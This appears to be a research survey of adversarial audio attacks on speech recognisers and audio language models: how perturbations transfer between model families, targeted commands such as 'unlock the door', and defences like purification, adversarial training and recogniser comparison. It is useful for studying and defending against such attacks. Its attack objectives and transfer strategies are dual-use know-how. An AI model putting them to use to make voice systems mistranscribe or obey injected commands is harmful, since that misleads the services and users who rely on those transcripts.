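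The attack may not be a clean case of transfer between model families. Whisper-small guided the search, but the search took place in the features of WavLM, a close relative of both targets. Changes that are easy to express in WavLM's features may also be changes its relatives are sensitive to. The attack in effect combined a model from each family, though it only had to make Whisper-small mistranscribe the speech. Repeating the attack with a vocoder that works from ordinary spectrograms would show how much WavLM contributes.

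The controls also don't show how much of the 40% comes from the search and how much from imperfect speech. When the team left out the part of the objective that causes errors, the rebuilt speech had an error rate of only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone doesn't explain the errors. But the paper compares this figure with Whisper-small's result on clean speech, and HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 might make more errors on rebuilt speech. A better control would make a random change of the same size to the features and test it on all the targets.

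### Pushing noise towards another sentence

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, kept the added noise but changed the objective. Their proxy was DeepSpeech2, a CTC model. Besides making it output a chosen sentence, the search makes the altered recording resemble real speech in which someone says that sentence:

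$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{attack}}+\beta\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the recording of the chosen sentence, $E$ is an early layer of WavLM, and $\beta$ is 180. The new term can be added to any gradient-based attack. Jin and colleagues added it to three: Carlini and Wagner's, one by Yakura and Sakuma meant to survive playback through a loudspeaker, and a faster one called FAAG. They tested 200 audiobook clips on two commercial services and Whisper-large-v3, and counted an attack as successful when more than half the characters in the transcript were wrong.

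| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 13% | 26% | 30% | 8.8 dB |
| with the new term | 39% | 62% | 60% | 8.8 dB |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 22% | 37% | 39% | 7.6 dB |
| with the new term | 41% | 65% | 60% | 8.1 dB |
| FAAG | 5% | 21% | 11% | 15.0 dB |
| with the new term | 28% | 41% | 42% | 13.1 dB |

The first two rows are the most informative because the noise is equally loud in both. Success on Whisper doubled, which must be due to the shape of the noise. The noise also transferred from a CTC model to an encoder-decoder model, so the difference in how these models produce text doesn't always stop an attack.

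Loudness still matters when comparing this attack with the failed one on Whisper-small. At 8.8 dB, the noise has about 13% of the speech's energy, compared with 1% at 20 dB, and it covers the whole recording instead of three seconds. Software rated the audio at about 1.7 out of 5, so people would have noticed the noise. The front ends may also have been more alike, since DeepSpeech2 works from spectrograms, as Whisper does, whereas the proxies in *Hearing the Unspoken* used the raw waveform.

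Jin and colleagues also tried different layers of WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 for the new term. Early layers helped most, and the benefit shrank with depth. They had expected the deeper layers, which represent more of the content, to transfer better. They attribute the result to early layers capturing basic patterns of sound that recognisers share, while deeper layers depend more on how each model learned. This fits the earlier suggestion that some universal perturbations work on many recognisers because they act like a second voice.

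The paper measures only errors on the target models, so it doesn't show that the attacker's chosen sentence transfers to them. It leaves that question for later work.

### Two methods meant to protect privacy

Jin and colleagues' AudioShield system also starts from DeepSpeech2 and a target sentence, but it rebuilds the speech from an altered code, as described earlier. The code comes from VITS, a speech synthesiser, rather than WavLM, so the results can't depend on a self-supervised model's features.

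The table compares AudioShield with three universal attacks that add noise directly. An attack again succeeds if at least half the characters are wrong. The test used 2,000 recordings of one to five seconds, and the team left out cases where a recogniser returned nothing or repeated a short string many times. The last row shows sound quality, which 49 listeners rated from 1 to 5.

| Target | Neekhara and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | AdvDDoS | AudioShield |
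|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 63% | 31% | 91% |
| Amazon | 32% | 50% | 19% | 78% |
| iFlytek | 75% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Alibaba | 58% | 51% | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen-Audio | 45% | 70% | 45% | 77% |
| MooER | 39% | 64% | 48% | 80% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 24% | 66% | 36% | 85% |
| Listener rating | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Whisper-large-v3 was the hardest of the seven models to fool with Neekhara and colleagues' noise, but the second easiest to fool with AudioShield. Its resistance to changes made on a CTC model evidently depends on the kind of change.

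The target sentence contributes to the success. Without the term that draws the perturbation towards the target sentence, success rates on iFlytek and Alibaba were only about 55%. Yet the attack causes transcription errors across model families without making the recognisers output the target. With "open the door" as the target, iFlytek transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time". Jin and colleagues also report that different recognisers often give different wrong transcripts for the same audio.

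AudioShield provides weaker evidence than rebuilt speech does about audio that people can still understand. Its listeners rated the sound but didn't transcribe it, and people could easily mishear words in audio rated 2.9. The comparison also uses the original recordings as its clean baseline, so it doesn't separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of passing speech through VITS.

*IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates. The system finds the most important words in a recording and asks a language model for plausible replacements. It makes the original words up to thirty times quieter and adds a perturbation over them so that the proxy, a version of DeepSpeech, outputs the replacements. An authorised listener can undo the change using data hidden in the audio.

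The altered audio misled five other recognisers, including Whisper and wav2vec, on 85.5% to 100% of recordings, depending on the recogniser and the collection of speech. Google's service got all 50 test recordings wrong.

These figures are weak evidence about transfer. Zhu and colleagues want to keep human eavesdroppers from hearing the important words too, so the recognisers fail where people would also fail. The word error rates on audiobooks fit this explanation. The rate was 10% on the proxy and between 11 and 13% on four of the five other recognisers, about what we would expect if they missed the hidden words and got most of the rest right. Whisper's rate was 29%, perhaps because its decoder filled the gaps with invented text. To measure transfer, the team would have to make the words equally quiet without the perturbation and count the errors that remain.

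### What separates the successes from the failure

The number of recognisers used to make an attack can't fully explain whether it transfers between families, since AudioShield used only one and still worked on Whisper. But using more than one model may help when the noise is faint. Olivier and colleagues made faint perturbations on two recognisers, and these caused many errors even on models without self-supervised pretraining. Rebuilt speech and the noise with the new term both used WavLM alongside a recogniser, which might also have helped them work on more models.

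An attack doesn't need to aim for a chosen sentence to transfer between families, either. Aiming for one improved AudioShield, but the search behind rebuilt speech only tried to make the correct transcript unlikely. How success is scored matters more. The attacks that transferred between families in these tests were scored on errors of any kind, which are much easier to cause than a chosen sentence. The best evidence that an attack can make a model from another family produce a chosen sentence is still the handful of phrases that Chen and colleagues obtained with loud perturbations.

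The most important difference between attacks that cross model families and those that don't seems to be the kind of change they make to the audio. Rebuilding and AudioShield alter the speech itself, and the noise with the new term takes on the sound of another sentence. Signal-processing attacks, which also cross between designs, change parts of the speech that most recognisers use. The attack that failed on Whisper added a faint pattern fitted to a single proxy. Loudness alone doesn't explain the difference. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM made recordings sound worse than rebuilding did, yet noise attacks of this type mostly failed on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

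The sceptic is therefore probably right about faint noise made on one model, but wrong about adversarial audio in general. The second judgement depends heavily on *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, because it is the only one of these papers that measured how well people could transcribe audio that transferred between model families.

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would attack Whisper-small with four kinds of audio, made by combining two methods (adding noise or rebuilding the speech) with two choices of proxy (wav2vec 2.0 alone or together with an encoder-decoder model unrelated to Whisper). The changes would cover the whole recording, and the vocoder would not use self-supervised features. Researchers would adjust the strength of each attack until people transcribed all four kinds equally well. They would also need random changes of the same size as a control, and a direct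 attack on Whisper-small to show how much damage is possible.

If rebuilt speech worked with wav2vec 2.0 alone and noise did not, the kind of change made to the audio would be the deciding factor. If noise worked once the second proxy was added, its earlier failure would come from relying on one model family. If the direct attack worked but nothing made on wav2vec 2.0 alone did, the sceptic would have good evidence of a real barrier between model families. Aiming all the attacks at a chosen sentence would also show, from the same recordings, whether anything more than errors can transfer between families.

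## What shared pretraining means for deployed systems and their defence

In their 2022 study, Olivier and colleagues expected attacks on speech recognisers to become "a practical, realistic threat" once companies put models like wav2vec 2.0 into production. They expected this because targeted attacks no longer required access to the target's weights, and other researchers had already made adversarial audio that survives playback through a loudspeaker.

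Four years later, the evidence supports only part of this. Perturbations made on public models cause heavy errors in recent systems, including commercial ones. But the strongest of these results, from *TransferBreaker* and T-SemAttack, come from attacks that have no target sentence and alter the digital file directly. *TransferBreaker* notes that playback through the air can weaken or distort a perturbation. The best evidence that a faint perturbation can make an unseen recogniser output a chosen sentence is still the 2022 study, which used public research models.

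### Which encoders recent systems use

The forecast also depended on production systems resembling wav2vec 2.0, but many of the known ones do not. Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni, for example, all use encoders derived from or similar to Whisper's. Ziv and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a company adds its own private language model and safety layers to an open encoder such as Whisper.

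Organisations still use self-supervised encoders for recognisers that they adapt to a particular language. Two of the four public models in *TransferBreaker*, Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR and MMS-1B, are of this kind. According to the paper, fine-tuning a public model is especially attractive for languages with moderate or small amounts of transcribed speech.

The field has not converged on one encoder, although Whisper and similar designs are prominent among audio language models. This judgement is based on a handful of mostly open systems. The origin of Gemini 3 Flash's encoder is not public, and Zhang and colleagues could test iFlytek, Doubao and GPT-4o-mini-transcribe only from the outside. Such tests can't show what share of commercial services use the same weights.

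Different encoders may still share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders with different training objectives take mel-based input and represent the content of speech in similar ways. The point about input doesn't apply to HuBERT, one of their proxies, which takes the raw waveform.

If many products use the same few encoders, an attacker can take as long as they need to prepare adversarial audio on a public copy of one. The threat might be less serious if larger and more varied training makes the models harder to fool, or if attackers can cause errors in transcripts but can't choose the resulting words.

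### Does more training make a model harder to fool?

Whisper is a good test of the first idea because OpenAI trained it on an unusually large and varied collection of speech. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared it with an ordinary Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech audiobooks. They had full access to every model, so the results concern robustness in general, not transfer.

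They first added white noise as loud as the speech. They then made untargeted perturbations at an SNR of 40 dB, which have a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy. The last column gives the share of recordings that they made each model transcribe as "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

| Model | Parameters | Clean WER | WER with white noise | WER under untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
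| LibriSpeech Transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89% | 63% | 100% |
| Whisper small, English only | 244 million | 1.9% | 46% | 54% | 82% |
| Whisper tiny, multilingual | 39 million | 5.8% | 93% | 96% | 82% |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 244 million | 2.0% | 52% | 62% | 53% |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 33% | 34% | 82% |

Whisper small made far fewer errors than the Transformer in white noise, but about as many under attack. Its varied training data evidently prepared it for ordinary noise but gave it little protection against a perturbation designed to fool it. Increasing model size helped more. Among the multilingual models, which were all trained on the same data, the error rate under attack fell from 96% for the smallest to 34% for the largest. The largest model still made as many errors with the faint perturbation as with noise that had 10,000 times as much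 energy.

Multilingual training seemed to make targeted attacks harder. Four sizes of Whisper come in both English-only and multilingual versions, and at each size the multilingual version was harder to fool. Across the four sizes, the attacks succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only models and 47 of 68 on the multilingual ones. The evidence is thin, since Olivier and Raj used the same 17 recordings throughout. They say they counted only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB, but they report an average SNR of 26.6 dB for the largest model, so its 82% success rate may include louder perturbations.

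Training on many languages also created a new weakness. A multilingual Whisper model identifies the language before it transcribes, unless the user specifies one. Olivier and Raj used perturbations at 45 dB to make Whisper medium misidentify the language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, this mistake alone pushed the word error rate above 100%. A universal perturbation, made from 70 sentences, raised error rates by 20 to 40 percentage points in the languages tested.

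How well an attack transfers depends partly on how close the proxy's training was to the target's. Olivier and colleagues attacked two versions of wav2vec 2.0 Large, one pretrained on 960 hours of audio and the other on 60,000. When the proxy was wav2vec 2.0 Base, pretrained on the same 960 hours, the character-level success rate was 45% on the 960-hour version and 29% on the 60,000-hour version. When the proxy was HuBERT-Large, pretrained on the same 60,000 hours, the 60,000-hour version was more vulnerable, with a success rate of 72% compared with 57% on the 960-hour version.

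More pretraining data also made wav2vec 2.0 Large a better proxy. Attacks made on the 60,000-hour version scored 47 to 52% against four Data2Vec and HuBERT models, compared with 27 to 34% for those made on the 960-hour version. Chance accounts for up to about 20 points of every score, but the difference is still large. If companies move to bigger public models, attackers can use those models too.

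In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, rebuilt speech made on Whisper-small also misled Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large, and it kept working in almost all the tests that used models trained to resist attacks or audio cleaned beforehand. By contrast, *Hearing the Unspoken* concludes that companies using encoder-decoder models such as Whisper gain substantial protection from perturbations made on CTC models. That conclusion is reasonable for faint noise from a CTC proxy, but it doesn't help a company whose recogniser descends from a public Whisper model, because the attacker can use that model as the proxy.

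### Spoiled transcripts and chosen sentences

The second consideration has better support. Most attacks that transfer between recent systems only cause errors, which is not enough to make a voice assistant obey a false command.

Transcription errors can be enough for other purposes, however. *TransferBreaker* lists evading content moderation, keyword search, audit logs and compliance monitoring. Whisper tends to write fluent but unrelated text, so a person who reads only the transcript may see no sign that anything went wrong.

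Ziv and colleagues give the main reason not to assume that attackers can't choose what a model outputs. Using only the encoder, they made Qwen2-Audio output a chosen command for most recordings. The language model receives the recording only through the encoder, so if the encoder represents the audio as "unlock the door", the language model has little other information about what was said.

But they did not test transfer to another system. Developers often train a borrowed encoder further, and the changes might stop the perturbation from producing a precise command. To test this, one could compute the perturbation on the public Whisper-large-v3 and play it to Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Success on both would come close to fulfilling the 2022 forecast, though with an encoder trained on transcripts rather than a self-supervised one.

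### Cleaning the audio first

The simplest defences change the audio before it reaches the recogniser and leave the recogniser itself unchanged. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the recording to try to mask the attacker's pattern. Olivier and Raj tested it on Whisper base. Under an attack at 40 dB, it cut the word error rate from 80% to 21%, but it raised the rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Adding stronger noise increased both error rates.

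Denoising software damages clean speech less, but it is designed for ordinary noise. *TransferBreaker* tested the denoiser CleanUNet in front of fine-tuned Whisper-medium models for Polish and Portuguese. CleanUNet reduced the error rate under attack from about 85% to 63%. A diffusion purifier, which adds noise and then uses a generative model to reconstruct clean speech, reduced it to 53% but more than doubled the error rate on clean speech, to 23% in Polish and 29% in Portuguese.

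Zhang and colleagues had more success with a different diffusion purifier, AudioPure, which cut VibeVoice-ASR's error rate under T-SemAttack from 104% to 22%. Two denoisers left VibeVoice-ASR's error rate at about 40% and Whisper's at around 100%. The attackers had not adapted their audio to the cleaning step, so these figures may overstate the protection. An attacker who knows which cleaning software a service uses can include it in the search for adversarial audio.

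### Training against the public model

Other defences change the recogniser itself. In adversarial training, the developer makes perturbations during training and teaches the model to transcribe the altered speech correctly. The standard version makes these perturbations against the model being trained, which prepares it for an attacker with full access. The central idea of *TransferBreaker* is that a company with a private model should train mostly on perturbations made against the public model, because that is the only model the attacker has.

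In the earlier example with three audio samples, the public model's gradient was $(3,-1,2)$ and the private model's was $(2,1,1)$, so a transferred step added $2\varepsilon$ to the private model's loss and the best possible step added $4\varepsilon$. Standard adversarial training is meant to reduce the $4\varepsilon$, while training against the public model is meant to reduce the $2\varepsilon$. If training against the public model changed the private gradient to $(1,2,1)$, the transferred step would add $\varepsilon-2\varepsilon+\varepsilon=0$, but an attacker who knew the new gradient could still add $4\varepsilon$. This method can therefore block attacks transferred from the public model while leaving the private model as vulnerable as before to attackers who know its gradient.

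To protect against better-informed attackers, the team makes some of the perturbations with both models, in ten steps. The first step weights the public model's gradient at 95% and the private model's at 5%, and the weights shift until they are equal at the last step. Each training example has an equal chance of receiving this kind of perturbation or one made on the public model alone.

The third component holds the model's internal representations steady. The complete training loss is

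$$L_t(x)+4\,L_t(x+\delta)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\lVert h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $L_t$ is the private model's loss on the correct transcript, $h_t$ is its encoder's output, $h_b$ is the output of the public model's encoder, and $d$ is the number of values compared. The last term penalises the private model if its representation of altered speech differs from the public model's representation of clean speech. The public model stays fixed during training. If both sides could change, the model could satisfy this term by giving every recording the same representation.

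Across all four models and three languages, the full method reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. Both methods raised the average on clean speech, from 16.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 18.9% with the full method and 20.3% with standard adversarial training.

The next table shows the components separately and averages the paper's results for Whisper-medium, Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR and MMS-1B in Polish and Portuguese. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and has trained a similar copy on other recordings.

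| Training of the private model | Clean speech | Attack made on the public model | Attack made on the attacker's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Perturbations from the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, with steady representations | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Both kinds of perturbation | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
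| Full method | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Most of the protection against the simpler attacker comes from the choice of perturbations. Holding the representations steady adds two or three points. The full method is slightly worse against this attacker than some simpler versions, but much better against the informed one. Against the informed attacker, it beats standard adversarial training by only two points, and the model still gets more than four in ten words wrong. An attacker with full access to the private model does about equally well against either method.

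Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Judged only by average word error rate, the full method helps when more than about one recording in 27 is an attack. When attacks are rarer, it adds more errors on clean speech than it prevents. A service that screens calls for threats might still accept those extra errors, since one successful attack could matter more than many small mistakes. Training also takes about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, though the finished model runs at the same speed.

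The results hold up reasonably well under stronger attacks. The team tried seven other methods, some designed to improve transfer, and none raised the error rate more than four points above the main attack's. The defence also worked for Finnish and Vietnamese, even with under three hours of recordings each, cutting the error rate under attack from about 95% to 26% and 35% respectively.

However, all these attacks add noise within a fixed limit. *TransferBreaker* does not include any targeted attacks, or any rebuilt speech, which got past other models trained to resist noise. In principle, a model that always produced the correct transcript under attack could not be made to output an attacker's chosen sentence instead, but a model that still makes errors might be.

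### A tokenizer that stays stable under noise

If many products share an encoder, its developer could in principle protect them all by making the encoder more robust. Zhang and colleagues take this approach with ROSETok, a speech tokenizer for audio language models. They argue that protecting the tokenizer takes fewer resources than retraining the language model that uses it.

ROSETok was trained in two stages. The first used about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. The model had to reconstruct the clean sound and represent the noisy speech the way Whisper represents the clean version. The second stage fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered with T-SemAttack.

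The table gives scores on the spoken-command test described earlier, where higher is better.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok after the first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok after the second stage | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

The first stage of training used no adversarial audio, yet after it ROSETok scored almost twice as high under attack as StableToken, which was also designed to resist noise. The second stage added another 15 points with little loss of performance on clean speech, though it slightly reduced the quality of the reconstructed sound.

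The final score is less impressive than it looks, because the second stage trained ROSETok on the same kind of attack that the test used, and because understanding a short command is easier than transcribing a sentence. The comparison doesn't show how well ROSETok would resist a different kind of attack, or one made on ROSETok itself. The second case matters most for a shared component, because attackers can download a robust encoder once a developer publishes it, and *TransferBreaker* shows how much protection disappears when they have full access.

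ROSETok's need for a good teacher could be another drawback. It learned to imitate Whisper, and replacing Whisper with HuBERT lowered the score on a related command test from 73.9 to 31.5. If many developers used Whisper as the teacher, their tokenizers might become more alike, making attacks transfer more easily even without shared weights. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from the argument that similar representations help attacks transfer.

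### Comparing several recognisers

An older proposal relies on poor transfer. A service runs each recording through several different recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree, which exposes an attack that fools only one of them.

Suppose an attack fools each of two recognisers on 40% of recordings. If their failures are independent, it fools both on $0.4\times0.4=16\%$. If they fail on exactly the same recordings, it fools both on 40%, and the second recogniser adds nothing. In between, the rate is

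$$P(\text{both fooled})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives 28%. A third independent recogniser would lower the 16% to 6.4%, but a third copy of the same encoder might leave it nearly unchanged.

The choice of recognisers therefore matters more than their number. Two versions of Whisper-medium fine-tuned by different companies would be a poor pair, since a perturbation made on the public model is likely to cause errors in both. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and Whisper would be better, since the faint noise in *Hearing the Unspoken* disrupted only the CTC models. But this pair could still fail together, because rebuilt speech caused errors in both kinds of model. Average error rates don't show whether two recognisers fail on the same recordings, so researchers would have to count joint failures to estimate the correlation.

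Two fooled recognisers can still disagree. Jin and colleagues found that different systems often produced different wrong transcripts of the same AudioShield audio, so comparing the transcripts would reveal the attack. Comparison is therefore better at detecting attacks that only spoil the transcript, although it can't recover the right words if every recogniser is wrong. It is least useful when the attacker chooses the sentence and the recognisers share an encoder. If the perturbations of Ziv and colleagues worked on two products with the same encoder, both would output "unlock the door", and their agreement would make the transcript seem correct.

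Muting sounds are an exception. Raina and colleagues found that a sound made for one size of Whisper had no effect on the others, so comparing the transcripts from two sizes would expose it at once, since one would be empty and the other complete.

The alarm must also tolerate small differences between transcripts, because recognisers disagree even about clean speech. If two recognisers each get 5% of words wrong, independently, both will transcribe a 20-word sentence perfectly only about 13% of the time. This tolerance could let an attack through, because an attacker may need to change only one word, such as "not".

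An attacker who knows which recognisers the service compares can also train the audio against public models related to all of them at once. Even with joint training, no muting sound worked on more than two Whisper models, but that could be enough against a service that compares only two recognisers.
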